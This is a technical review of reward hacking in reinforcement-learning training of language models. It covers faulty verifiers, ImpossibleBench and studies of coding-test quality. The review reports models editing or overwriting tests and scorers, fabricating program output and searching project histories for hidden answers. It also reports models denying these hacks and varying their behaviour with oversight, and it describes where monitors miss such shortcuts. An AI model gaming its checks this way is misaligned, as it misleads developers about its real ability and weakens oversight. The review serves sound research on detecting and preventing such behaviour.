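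The verifier's error rate then rises during training. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are right, 76 are wrong and fail, and 4 are wrong but pass because they contain the word. The verifier accepts 4 of the 80 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate is 5% and Youden's J is 0.95. If the errors were random, the model would learn almost normally. But training reinforces all 24 passing answers equally. If the model eventually gives only these two kinds of passing answer, in the same proportions, one answer in six is wrong. Every wrong answer then passes, so J is zero. On a task the model never solves, the only passing answers are those with the word, so eventually all its answers contain it.

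A feature that causes such an error, like the word in this example, is called a trigger. Producing a trigger to collect the reward is a form of reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure.

### Arithmetic with a faulty verifier

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) examines how different verifier errors affect models trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the correct answers, the researchers could add known errors to the verifier and still measure each model's true accuracy. They used DAPO to train two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with four answers per question. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct verifier.

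The researchers compared random errors with four systematic ones:

- **Format:** the verifier rejects right answers that contain a common marker for displayed formulas or, in a second version, right answers that lack it.
- **Language:** it rejects right answers written in English.
- **Closeness:** it accepts wrong answers that are near the right one.
- **Keyword:** it accepts any answer that contains a chosen word.

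The table shows pass@1 on 500 new questions after training.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
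| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up about as good as with a correct verifier. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it gets worse. Two of the OLMo runs classed as delays were still 9 and 13.5 points behind when training stopped, so the label is generous for them.

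Systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. The language error was the most extreme case, since at first the verifier rejected almost every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept writing in English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify the text. Both models then learned the arithmetic. But if the verifier rejects all answers to one kind of question, a model can't get around the error, because it gets no reward to learn from on those questions.

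The closeness error made accuracy plateau. The right answer to the sum above is 79.637, so a verifier with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost all rewards within a group were then equal, and learning stalled. Accuracy didn't fall, because getting close to the right answer takes most of the arithmetic needed to find it exactly.

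A verifier with a strictly lower initial error rate can do more damage. Halving the range of answers the verifier accepted, so that it covered only answers above the correct one or only answers below it, reduced the verifier's errors at the start of training. But the models ended up worse than with the full range, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward trained them to overestimate or underestimate.

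### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

Each keyword guaranteed the reward, but the models answered differently depending on which one was the trigger. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", they wrote a short program and made up its output, since they had no way to run it. One made-up answer to the sum above was −33.054.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They sample answers from the model, compute each answer's advantage using a correct verifier, and average over the answers that contain the trigger *t*:

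$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and A* is the true advantage. In the earlier example, each right answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. The conditional advantage is therefore +0.26 for a word that appears in two right and two wrong answers, and −0.77 for a word that appears only in wrong answers.

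The outcome also depends on how often the model writes the trigger before training. To study both factors, the researchers trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The untrained model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its answers. The paper describes four of these runs in detail:

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Share right after training |
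|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The first two phrases tend to appear in right answers, so they spread along with correct reasoning until every answer passed and learning stalled. The other two have almost the same negative conditional advantage, but only one of them spread. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. The model stopped using "Let me verify", which was less than half as common.

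Group size helps explain why a trigger's frequency matters so much. If a phrase is equally likely to appear in every answer, 78% of groups of four answers don't contain "let me verify", while 58% don't contain "reason step by". Rewards are correct in groups without the trigger, so training on them reinforces habits associated with correct answers. A rare trigger associated with wrong answers can therefore disappear before it spreads.

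An error's effect depends on the model as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the error did not harm it. But the closeness error, which only stalled the base models, made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested.

How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" fooled the verifier 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error, and training was almost normal. This is probably because a trigger that works half the time earns more reward than an ordinary answer only while the model solves fewer than half the questions.

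As a remedy, the researchers tried using a correct verifier for some of the steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough that training which would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing the collapse required using it for every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the models learned arithmetic only from the steps with the correct verifier.

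### From sums to software

The three outcomes held up across random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the task was narrow and the researchers chose the errors by hand. They name code generation as a setting that still needs testing.

Some of the errors resemble those of test suites. The closeness error, for example, is similar to a suite with too few inputs accepting programs that are nearly right. The main difference is that "python" worked on every question, while a gap in a test suite usually affects only one task. A model that learns to omit the century rule for leap years because no test covers 1900 gains nothing when its next task is to sort a list. A habit helps across many coding tasks only if they share a weakness, such as test files the model can edit or a project history that contains the fix. The closest counterpart to "python"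 is therefore probably a habit of searching for an existing answer or interfering with the tests, rather than a particular kind of bug.

Studies of other verifiers agree with the arithmetic results. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of errors matters more than how often they occur, and that the most harmful errors are false positives a model can find and reproduce. In one study they describe, the verifier was a language model that tended to accept answers with certain openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs came to consist of the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

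Two of the studies let the model overwrite the program that scored it. In the first, two of eight models learned to overwrite it, and their real performance stalled. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained such a hack. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all. In the second study, by the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the programming problems. The researchers then reduced the advantage of answers for which the model's internal activity resembled a known shortcut. This cut the hacking rate to 24.9% and raised the share of problems solved to 12.0%.

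The survey's conclusion covers the direction of effects but not their size, because the studies differ too much in models and methods to compare numbers. The survey takes the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, whose experiment is still the main controlled test of it. Nobody has yet derived a formula for exploitable errors like the one Rad and colleagues derived for random errors.

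### Tests that no correct program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a coding agent's passing program solves the task or just satisfies the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making tests that contradict the task description. In some tasks they changed one expected output, for example from 2 to 3, and in others they kept the original check and added one that contradicted it. Any program that passes must violate the description, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

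Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. For SWE-bench, the researchers dropped any task whose altered tests still passed with the original fix or with the code left unchanged. The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. The researchers instructed them to follow the description, to stop and report any faulty tests, and not to modify the tests.

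GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed expected output and 54% of those with contradictory checks, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed expected output. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as recognising the test inputs and returning the expected values.

Strict instructions greatly reduced cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory checks, where GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks with a loose prompt and 1% with the strict one. The loosest prompt asked the agent to pass all tests, so some of the cheating could have been obedience. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time with a prompt that asked only for a function matching the description. Strict instructions helped less on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus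 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Letting agents end the session by flagging the task for a person worked better for some models. With this option, GPT-5's rate of exploiting the tests on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Cheating fell because an agent that can't see the tests can't guess the deliberately wrong answers they require, so the drop doesn't show whether the agents would have stopped trying to cheat. In training on repository tasks, by contrast, the hidden tests have a right answer, which an agent may be able to find somewhere else.

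### Looking for the answer

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models hard, unseen problems after removing every copy of the answer from the environment. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer. The models typically searched the project's history first, then the version-control system's internal storage, and then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Most of these attempts were on the hardest problems.

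Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That would fit with GRPO, which reinforces a passing answer most strongly on tasks where the model otherwise fails. But the study examined finished models, not their training, so capable agents may instead think of searching on their own when they get stuck.

Data from a training environment shows which shortcuts are rewarded. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team reviewed sessions of its Qwen-Turbo model working on training tasks. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. The table shows some of the behaviours the team found.

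| Behaviour | Share of sessions | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100% | 59.99% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Changing the test-running software | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

The Qwen team takes this as evidence that securing the environment removed much of the benefit of tampering and searching the history, but not of retrieving a solution. The pass rates are only a rough guide to how much each shortcut helps, because models may take shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, which they would fail more often anyway. The 12-point difference may therefore understate the benefit of retrieving a solution.

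It is less clear whether models know that their shortcuts are unwanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour depended on what it believed about oversight and the grader's capability, which suggests that the behaviour was more than a crude habit. But *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that when models were asked about their cheating in cybersecurity tests, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

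### Penalising shortcuts during training

The Qwen team then tested whether it could train the model to stop using the shortcuts. A monitor recorded each session's commands, network use, opened and edited files, and final patch. It compared these with a list of suspicious patterns, such as looking for the original fix online. When a session matched a high-risk pattern, a penalty reduced its reward. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer examined recent sessions, especially those that had passed the tests or set off the monitor, and the team added recurring new shortcuts to the list.

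The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. A pass is "hacked" if the session also set off the monitor and "clean" otherwise. The last column is the sum of the two.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
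| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

Training with the monitor lowered the ordinary pass rate by almost eight points on average, so a developer who looked only at test results would have picked the model trained without it. But without the monitor, clean passes dropped sharply late in training while the ordinary pass rate stayed high. Egashira and colleagues found the same gap between real and rewarded performance in arithmetic, and this study found it in a coding agent with an ordinary test suite. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, lists no training study of this kind.

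The rise in clean passes probably overstates how much better the model became at programming. A session that looked up a fix counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task without looking, so the 40.22% understates the first model's ability. The measurement also depends on the monitor that supplied the penalty, so if the model switched to shortcuts that weren't on the monitor's list, those sessions would count as clean passes. Updating the list reduces this risk but can't remove it.

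How much a monitor misses depends on the task. When Zhong and colleagues had language models review sessions in which an agent had cheated, the models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases of hacking on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. AISI's models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

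Another option is to remove opportunities for exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tool-use tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a check or changing a function used in scoring. Gupta and Joshi report that the models' exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%, and that securing the environments cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

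### Rates in the newest models

In early December 2026, several news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. An agent fails if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test therefore covers carelessness as well as attempts to fool a verifier.

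iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% may mean little, but the gap between these seven models and the rest is too large to be chance. The figures compare developers rather than successive models, so they don't show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models have improved. Gemini 3.8 Flash is older than Google's Gemini 4 models, so its rate may not apply to them.

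Gray Swan has business ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* notes that one of its founders, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are all clients, so client relationships alone don't explain the ranking. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself.

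A low rate on this test doesn't mean that a model rarely cheats on difficult programming tasks. Gui's study, published less than a month earlier, found that nearly every model tried to cheat, but it used much harder problems and counted failed searches for an answer. AISI also found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models didn't consistently try more or less often, and AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially influence how often models try.

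### Effects beyond the training tasks

A model that learns to hack coding tasks may also start to behave differently elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, which the model learned to hack. Once successful hacks passed 2% of attempts, the model's scores for misaligned behaviour began to rise on all six of Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic compared this with a run that used the same tasks but discouraged hacking, which helps separate the effect of hacking from that of coding practice. The synthetic documents made hacks easier to discover, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens after a model learns to hack than of how often models learn to hack on their own.

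Hacking can also spread from minor cases to more serious ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples in which cheating caused only minor harm. On new tasks where cheating would do more harm, its hacking rate rose from 28% to 78%. The model learned to cheat by imitating examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how far hacking spreads when a model discovers it through rewards. Fine-tuning on insecure code can also change a model's behaviour broadly, as a later section explains.

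In both experiments, the models learned to cheat deliberately. Neither tested whether a model's behaviour elsewhere changes when it is rewarded for an honest attempt with an undetected bug, such as a leap-year function without the century rule.

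## Training on test suites with their natural errors

In the experiments described above, researchers either inserted errors into the verifier or watched models find ways around the tests. The errors in an ordinary test suite are more isolated, because a missing test usually affects only one task. Three studies from the second half of 2026 measured the effect of such errors by training models on real suites and on corrected versions.

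### The same tasks with weaker and stronger tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 MBPP tasks, using two different sets of tests as the reward. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task. The others replaced these with the extra tests EvalPlus had generated, about 105 per task. The two setups were otherwise identical. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B five times with each suite, for 400 steps per run, and repeated the experiment with two other models of similar size. Zhang chose the main comparisons and the threshold for a harmful effect before collecting the data.

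Compared with the stronger suite, the original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but made almost no difference to what the model learned. When both models were scored with the extra tests on 292 other tasks, the one trained on the stronger suite scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74).

With the original tests, 58.8% of the programs written during training earned the reward, but only 50.0% passed both suites, and the other 8.8% passed only the original one. With the extra tests, 50.4% earned the reward. The two models therefore wrote programs of about the same quality, and the first earned more reward because the original tests were easier to pass.

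The 8.8% is 2,821 programs, all of which Zhang classified under written rules. Of these, 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others had failed the extra tests for reasons that weren't the program's fault, such as a wrong expected output, an input that the task rules out or a time limit. The share classified as wrong was 68.8% under the first version of the rules, and it fell as Zhang recognised more of these cases. The shares of wrong programs for the other two models were 45.4% and 62.8%. For Qwen, about 7% of all rewarded programs were clearly wrong.

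A check that took little compute showed before training which tasks would often produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and looked for any that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 tasks with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the test suites of 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

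### Why the mistakes didn't spread

The false positives seem to be mistakes the models already made before training. They made up about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests, both before training and at the end of it. Of the 11 recurring wrong outputs Zhang examined, nine were at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among those from training.

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, two correct ones and three wrong ones pass the tests, and the other three fail. All five passing programs get an advantage of +0.77, so training makes the correct and the wrong ones more likely in roughly the same proportion. It reduces the number of failing programs but hardly changes the share of passing programs that are wrong.

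The balance disappears when every program that passes is wrong, because training then reinforces only the mistake. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups that had any passing program. Even so, the share of false positives didn't grow in 400 steps. It also didn't grow when Zhang trained the other two models for 800 steps, though there was too little data for Llama-3.2-1B to rule out a rise of several percentage points.

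Errors in the tests had little time to affect the models, since the published counts imply that each task came up only about three times in a 400-step run. The models also learned little, gaining 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. Zhang's analysis can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points from the weaker tests, which would be about a third of the average gain.

A flaw shared by many tasks can have a much larger effect. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a 9-billion-parameter model trained on repository tasks whose project histories still contained the fix. The share of sessions in which the model ran a command to look at later commits rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200.

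### Checking every assertion in a training set

Repository tasks have more varied errors than MBPP, because their tests often require things the issue doesn't mention. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 such tasks. They used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and looked for false negatives as follows:

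1. Both models read each assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests and judge whether it could reject a correct patch.
2. If either model flags an assertion, each model writes a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail.
3. The tests run on these patches. A false negative counts only if the tests reject a patch that its author considers a reasonable reading of the issue.
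4. If the models disagree or are unsure, each reviews the other's patch and they debate the case.

Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. About half of the verdicts involved behaviour the issue doesn't require. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

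Running the patches proves that the tests reject them, but the models still decide whether the patches are reasonable, so two of the researchers checked 45 flagged assertions without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that the issue and the code left the detail open in all 8 cases from tasks that the untrained model never solved, but in only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. Some verdicts on the second kind of task are probably too strict.

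Stronger support comes from 184 tasks in which Zhang and colleagues successfully added the missing requirement to the issue. In one, the hidden test required a particular error message that the issue didn't give. The untrained model solved the original task in none of eight attempts and the repaired task in seven of eight. Across the repaired tasks measured before and after the change, successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts. On unchanged tasks, the average was the same when measured again.

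The audit also examined 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests and found that 26.1% were wrong. A patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke existing behaviour that the reference fix preserved. The true rate could be higher, because this rule misses incomplete fixes and another 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined. But two people who checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong agreed with the verdict on only 10 and 12 of them, so the rate could also be lower.

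### A correct fix with the wrong words

One task from pandas, a data-analysis library, shows how a false negative affects training. The `read_json` function accepted either JSON text or a file, and the task is to add a warning when a program passes the text directly. Programmers would have to wrap the text in a `StringIO` object instead. The task description doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test passes only if the warning uses the pandas developers' exact wording.

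In one group from the training runs, all eight patches added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' wording and passed. Four others failed only the test that checked this wording. The study used the Dr. GRPO variant, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so each passing patch got an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one got −0.25. Training therefore made those four patches less likely solely because they worded the warning differently.

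This happened in more than one group. The task came up six times in the two runs with detailed records, and 15 patches failed only because of this test. Eleven of them passed once Zhang and colleagues removed the check on the wording. A model can pass that check only by remembering the text from a later version of pandas or by guessing it, and neither makes it better at fixing bugs.

### What a pass-rate filter removes

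Many of the SWE-Gym tasks that the model never solves are mislabelled. Developers often drop such tasks because they assume they are too hard. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the untrained model never solved had false negatives that the researchers couldn't or didn't try to repair, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the flawed tasks in the sample.

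Flawed tasks hardly change what the model learns, because under GRPO it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The table shows, for three training runs, how many groups on flawed tasks had mixed rewards and therefore affected the model.

| Flawed tasks | Number of tasks | Groups with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 | 21 |
| Sometimes solved before training | 85 | 461 |

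The filter removes the first row, which accounts for only 4% of the mixed groups on flawed tasks, but keeps the second, which supplies almost a fifth of all the mixed groups in training. A filter that discards groups with equal rewards, as DAPO does, has the same limitation because it tests only whether the rewards differ, not whether they are correct.

Some groups on flawed tasks may still give useful rewards, since a test suite with one unfair assertion can still reject broken patches. To see how often the unfair assertions mattered, the researchers removed them from 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks and ran the tests again. Of the patches that had earned no reward, 30% now passed. These newly passing patches appeared in 26 of the 49 mixed groups on these tasks.

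### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three 80-step runs on each. The audited set had almost the same difficulty as the original set. The filtered set was easier than the original because sometimes-solved tasks replaced the never-solved ones. The last set was the audited one with extra tests to catch wrong patches. The table gives average pass@1 on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro.

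| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than those trained on the original tasks. Averaged over both benchmarks, all three audited runs beat all three original ones. If the choice of tasks made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 20, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming. An earlier screening had already removed the worst tasks from the original set, so a comparison with completely unscreened data might show a larger gain.

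On 100 other tasks used to choose checkpoints, models trained on the original and audited sets scored similarly up to step 40. The models trained on the original tasks then got worse, ending at 48.0% compared with 53.0% for the audited set. Fewer misleading rewards in the audited set would explain this gap, but so would its hard tasks, because more of them could be solved and the model could learn from those. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also provides little evidence about repairing tasks as opposed to replacing them, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired description.

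The case against the pass-rate filter is weaker than it looks from the averages, because one filtered run finished 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's 1.4 but less than the audited set's 3.9.

Training with the extra tests made no detectable difference to the models' behaviour. The tests covered 143 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches. The training reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points, but it fell by about as much when the researchers applied the new tests to patches from runs trained without them. In the two pairs of runs compared, the models trained with the extra tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the models trained without them. The stricter tests for MBPP also changed the score much more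 than the model's behaviour.

### Where stronger tests did help

Liu and colleagues reached a different result with a larger set of tasks. They started with 17,861 tasks from three public collections, all of which had passed the usual admission check. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible but wrong patches for each task and scored them with the training tests. For 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward. One of these tasks is to fix a function for inverting an image's colours that crashes on black-and-white images. The only new test calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes.

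The agent then strengthened the tests for these tasks, with instructions to check only what followed from the issue or from the project's established behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the raw tests and once with the strengthened ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with strengthened tests scored 59.1% at step 200. The model trained with raw tests scored at most 55.5% at any checkpoint up to step 350.

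The table sets this result beside the two studies that found no clear gain.

| | Zhang | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1.5 billion parameters | 9 billion | 4 billion |
| Tasks with changed tests | 250 of 250 | 143 of 512 | 4,889 of 4,889 |
| Runs per test suite | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Gain from stronger tests, in points | 0.2 | −0.1 and 1.1 | at least 3.6 at step 200 |

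The results probably conflict partly because the studies strengthened the tests for different shares of their tasks. In Arctic-SWE, every task in the comparison had raw tests known to accept a wrong patch. In the SWE-Gym study, only 28% of the tasks got new tests, which rejected roughly 7% of all passing patches. The new SWE-Gym tests caught only patches that broke existing behaviour, while those in Arctic-SWE also targeted patches that didn't properly fix the issue. A model probably learns more from being penalised for an incomplete fix, because it can avoid one by reading the issue more carefully.

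The training procedure may have added to the gain. Liu and colleagues permanently retired a task as soon as all eight attempts in a group passed. By step 250, 40.9% of the tasks had been retired with the raw tests, compared with 29.0% with the strengthened tests. Some tasks must have been retired early because wrong patches passed. The model trained on raw tests therefore received some wrong rewards and also lost tasks it hadn't mastered. The SWE-Gym study didn't retire tasks, so weak tests didn't have this side effect there.

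Chance could also explain the gap, since each suite had only one run. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues treat differences below about two points as normal variation between runs. The gap here was larger, at least 3.6 points, and the strengthened run was ahead at every matched checkpoint. But checkpoints from one run aren't independent, so leading at all of them is weaker evidence than leading in several separate runs.

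The tests used for the final scores are also imperfect. SWE-bench Verified accepts some wrong patches, so a model that learned to avoid such patches might not score any higher. This could hide a benefit in both repository studies, but it can't explain why only one of them found a gain. It also doesn't fully explain the SWE-Gym result, because the trained models barely improved even on the new tests. The MBPP study avoided the problem by scoring both models with the stronger suite.

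The studies suggest that strengthening tests helps when a large share of the training tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. How much it would help with an ordinary collection of tasks is unknown. In Liu and colleagues' audit, 30% of tasks had tests known to accept a wrong patch, so the gain would probably be smaller than in a comparison made up entirely of such tasks.

Arctic-SWE also supports the main SWE-Gym result, that audited tasks make better training data. The agent accepted 7,500 tasks in which the issue, the tests and the reference fix agreed, 1,233 of them after adding a missing requirement to the issue. A model trained on these did better at all five matched checkpoints than one trained on 7,500 other tasks. The agent had rejected more than 90% of those other tasks, so the comparison exaggerates what a developer would gain by auditing an ordinary mixture.

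### When the task statement fixes the answer

Programming contests avoid much of the difficulty with unstated requirements because the problem statement defines the allowed inputs and the correct outputs. Thousands of human solutions with known verdicts are also available for checking the tests. But contest sites rarely publish their tests, so people building training sets have to generate their own.

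CodeContests, a widely used training set, produced many of its tests by randomly changing existing inputs. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests had valid inputs. For example, some problems ask for an order in which to do a set of tasks when some must come before others, and a random change can make these requirements circular, so that no order exists. Even with valid inputs, many such problems have several right answers, but CodeContests accepted only one. The researchers ran 1.72 million human submissions on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions, so Youden's J was at most 0.1.

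To replace these tests, Wang and colleagues had a language model write three programs for each problem: one to generate inputs, one to check that the inputs obey the rules, and one to judge answers when a problem has several right ones. They then used DAPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on each dataset. On LiveCodeBench, training with the new tests raised pass@1 from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

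These gains can't be attributed to the quality of the tests alone. One part of the paper says that both datasets used the same problems, while another says that the new version kept only problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. If the second description is right, the selection of problems may have contributed to the gains. The old tests also made thousands of problems practically unsolvable, so the new tests gave the model more problems to learn from as well as more accurate rewards.

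He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, concentrated on wrong programs that pass because the test inputs are too easy. In one problem, a program has to add up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A method that retraces each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which tend to be shallow, but it runs out of time on a long chain, where paths can be almost as long as the whole tree. The researchers asked a model to describe flawed solutions like this one and then to write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions fail. To get the expected outputs, they ran up to eight human solutions and kept the results only if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

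The new tests were much more accurate than those of TACO, an older dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. When a 7-billion-parameter model attempted the hardest problems, only 18% of its programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 56% of those that passed the new tests. He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems with each set of tests. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

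| Tests used as the reward | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| New tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

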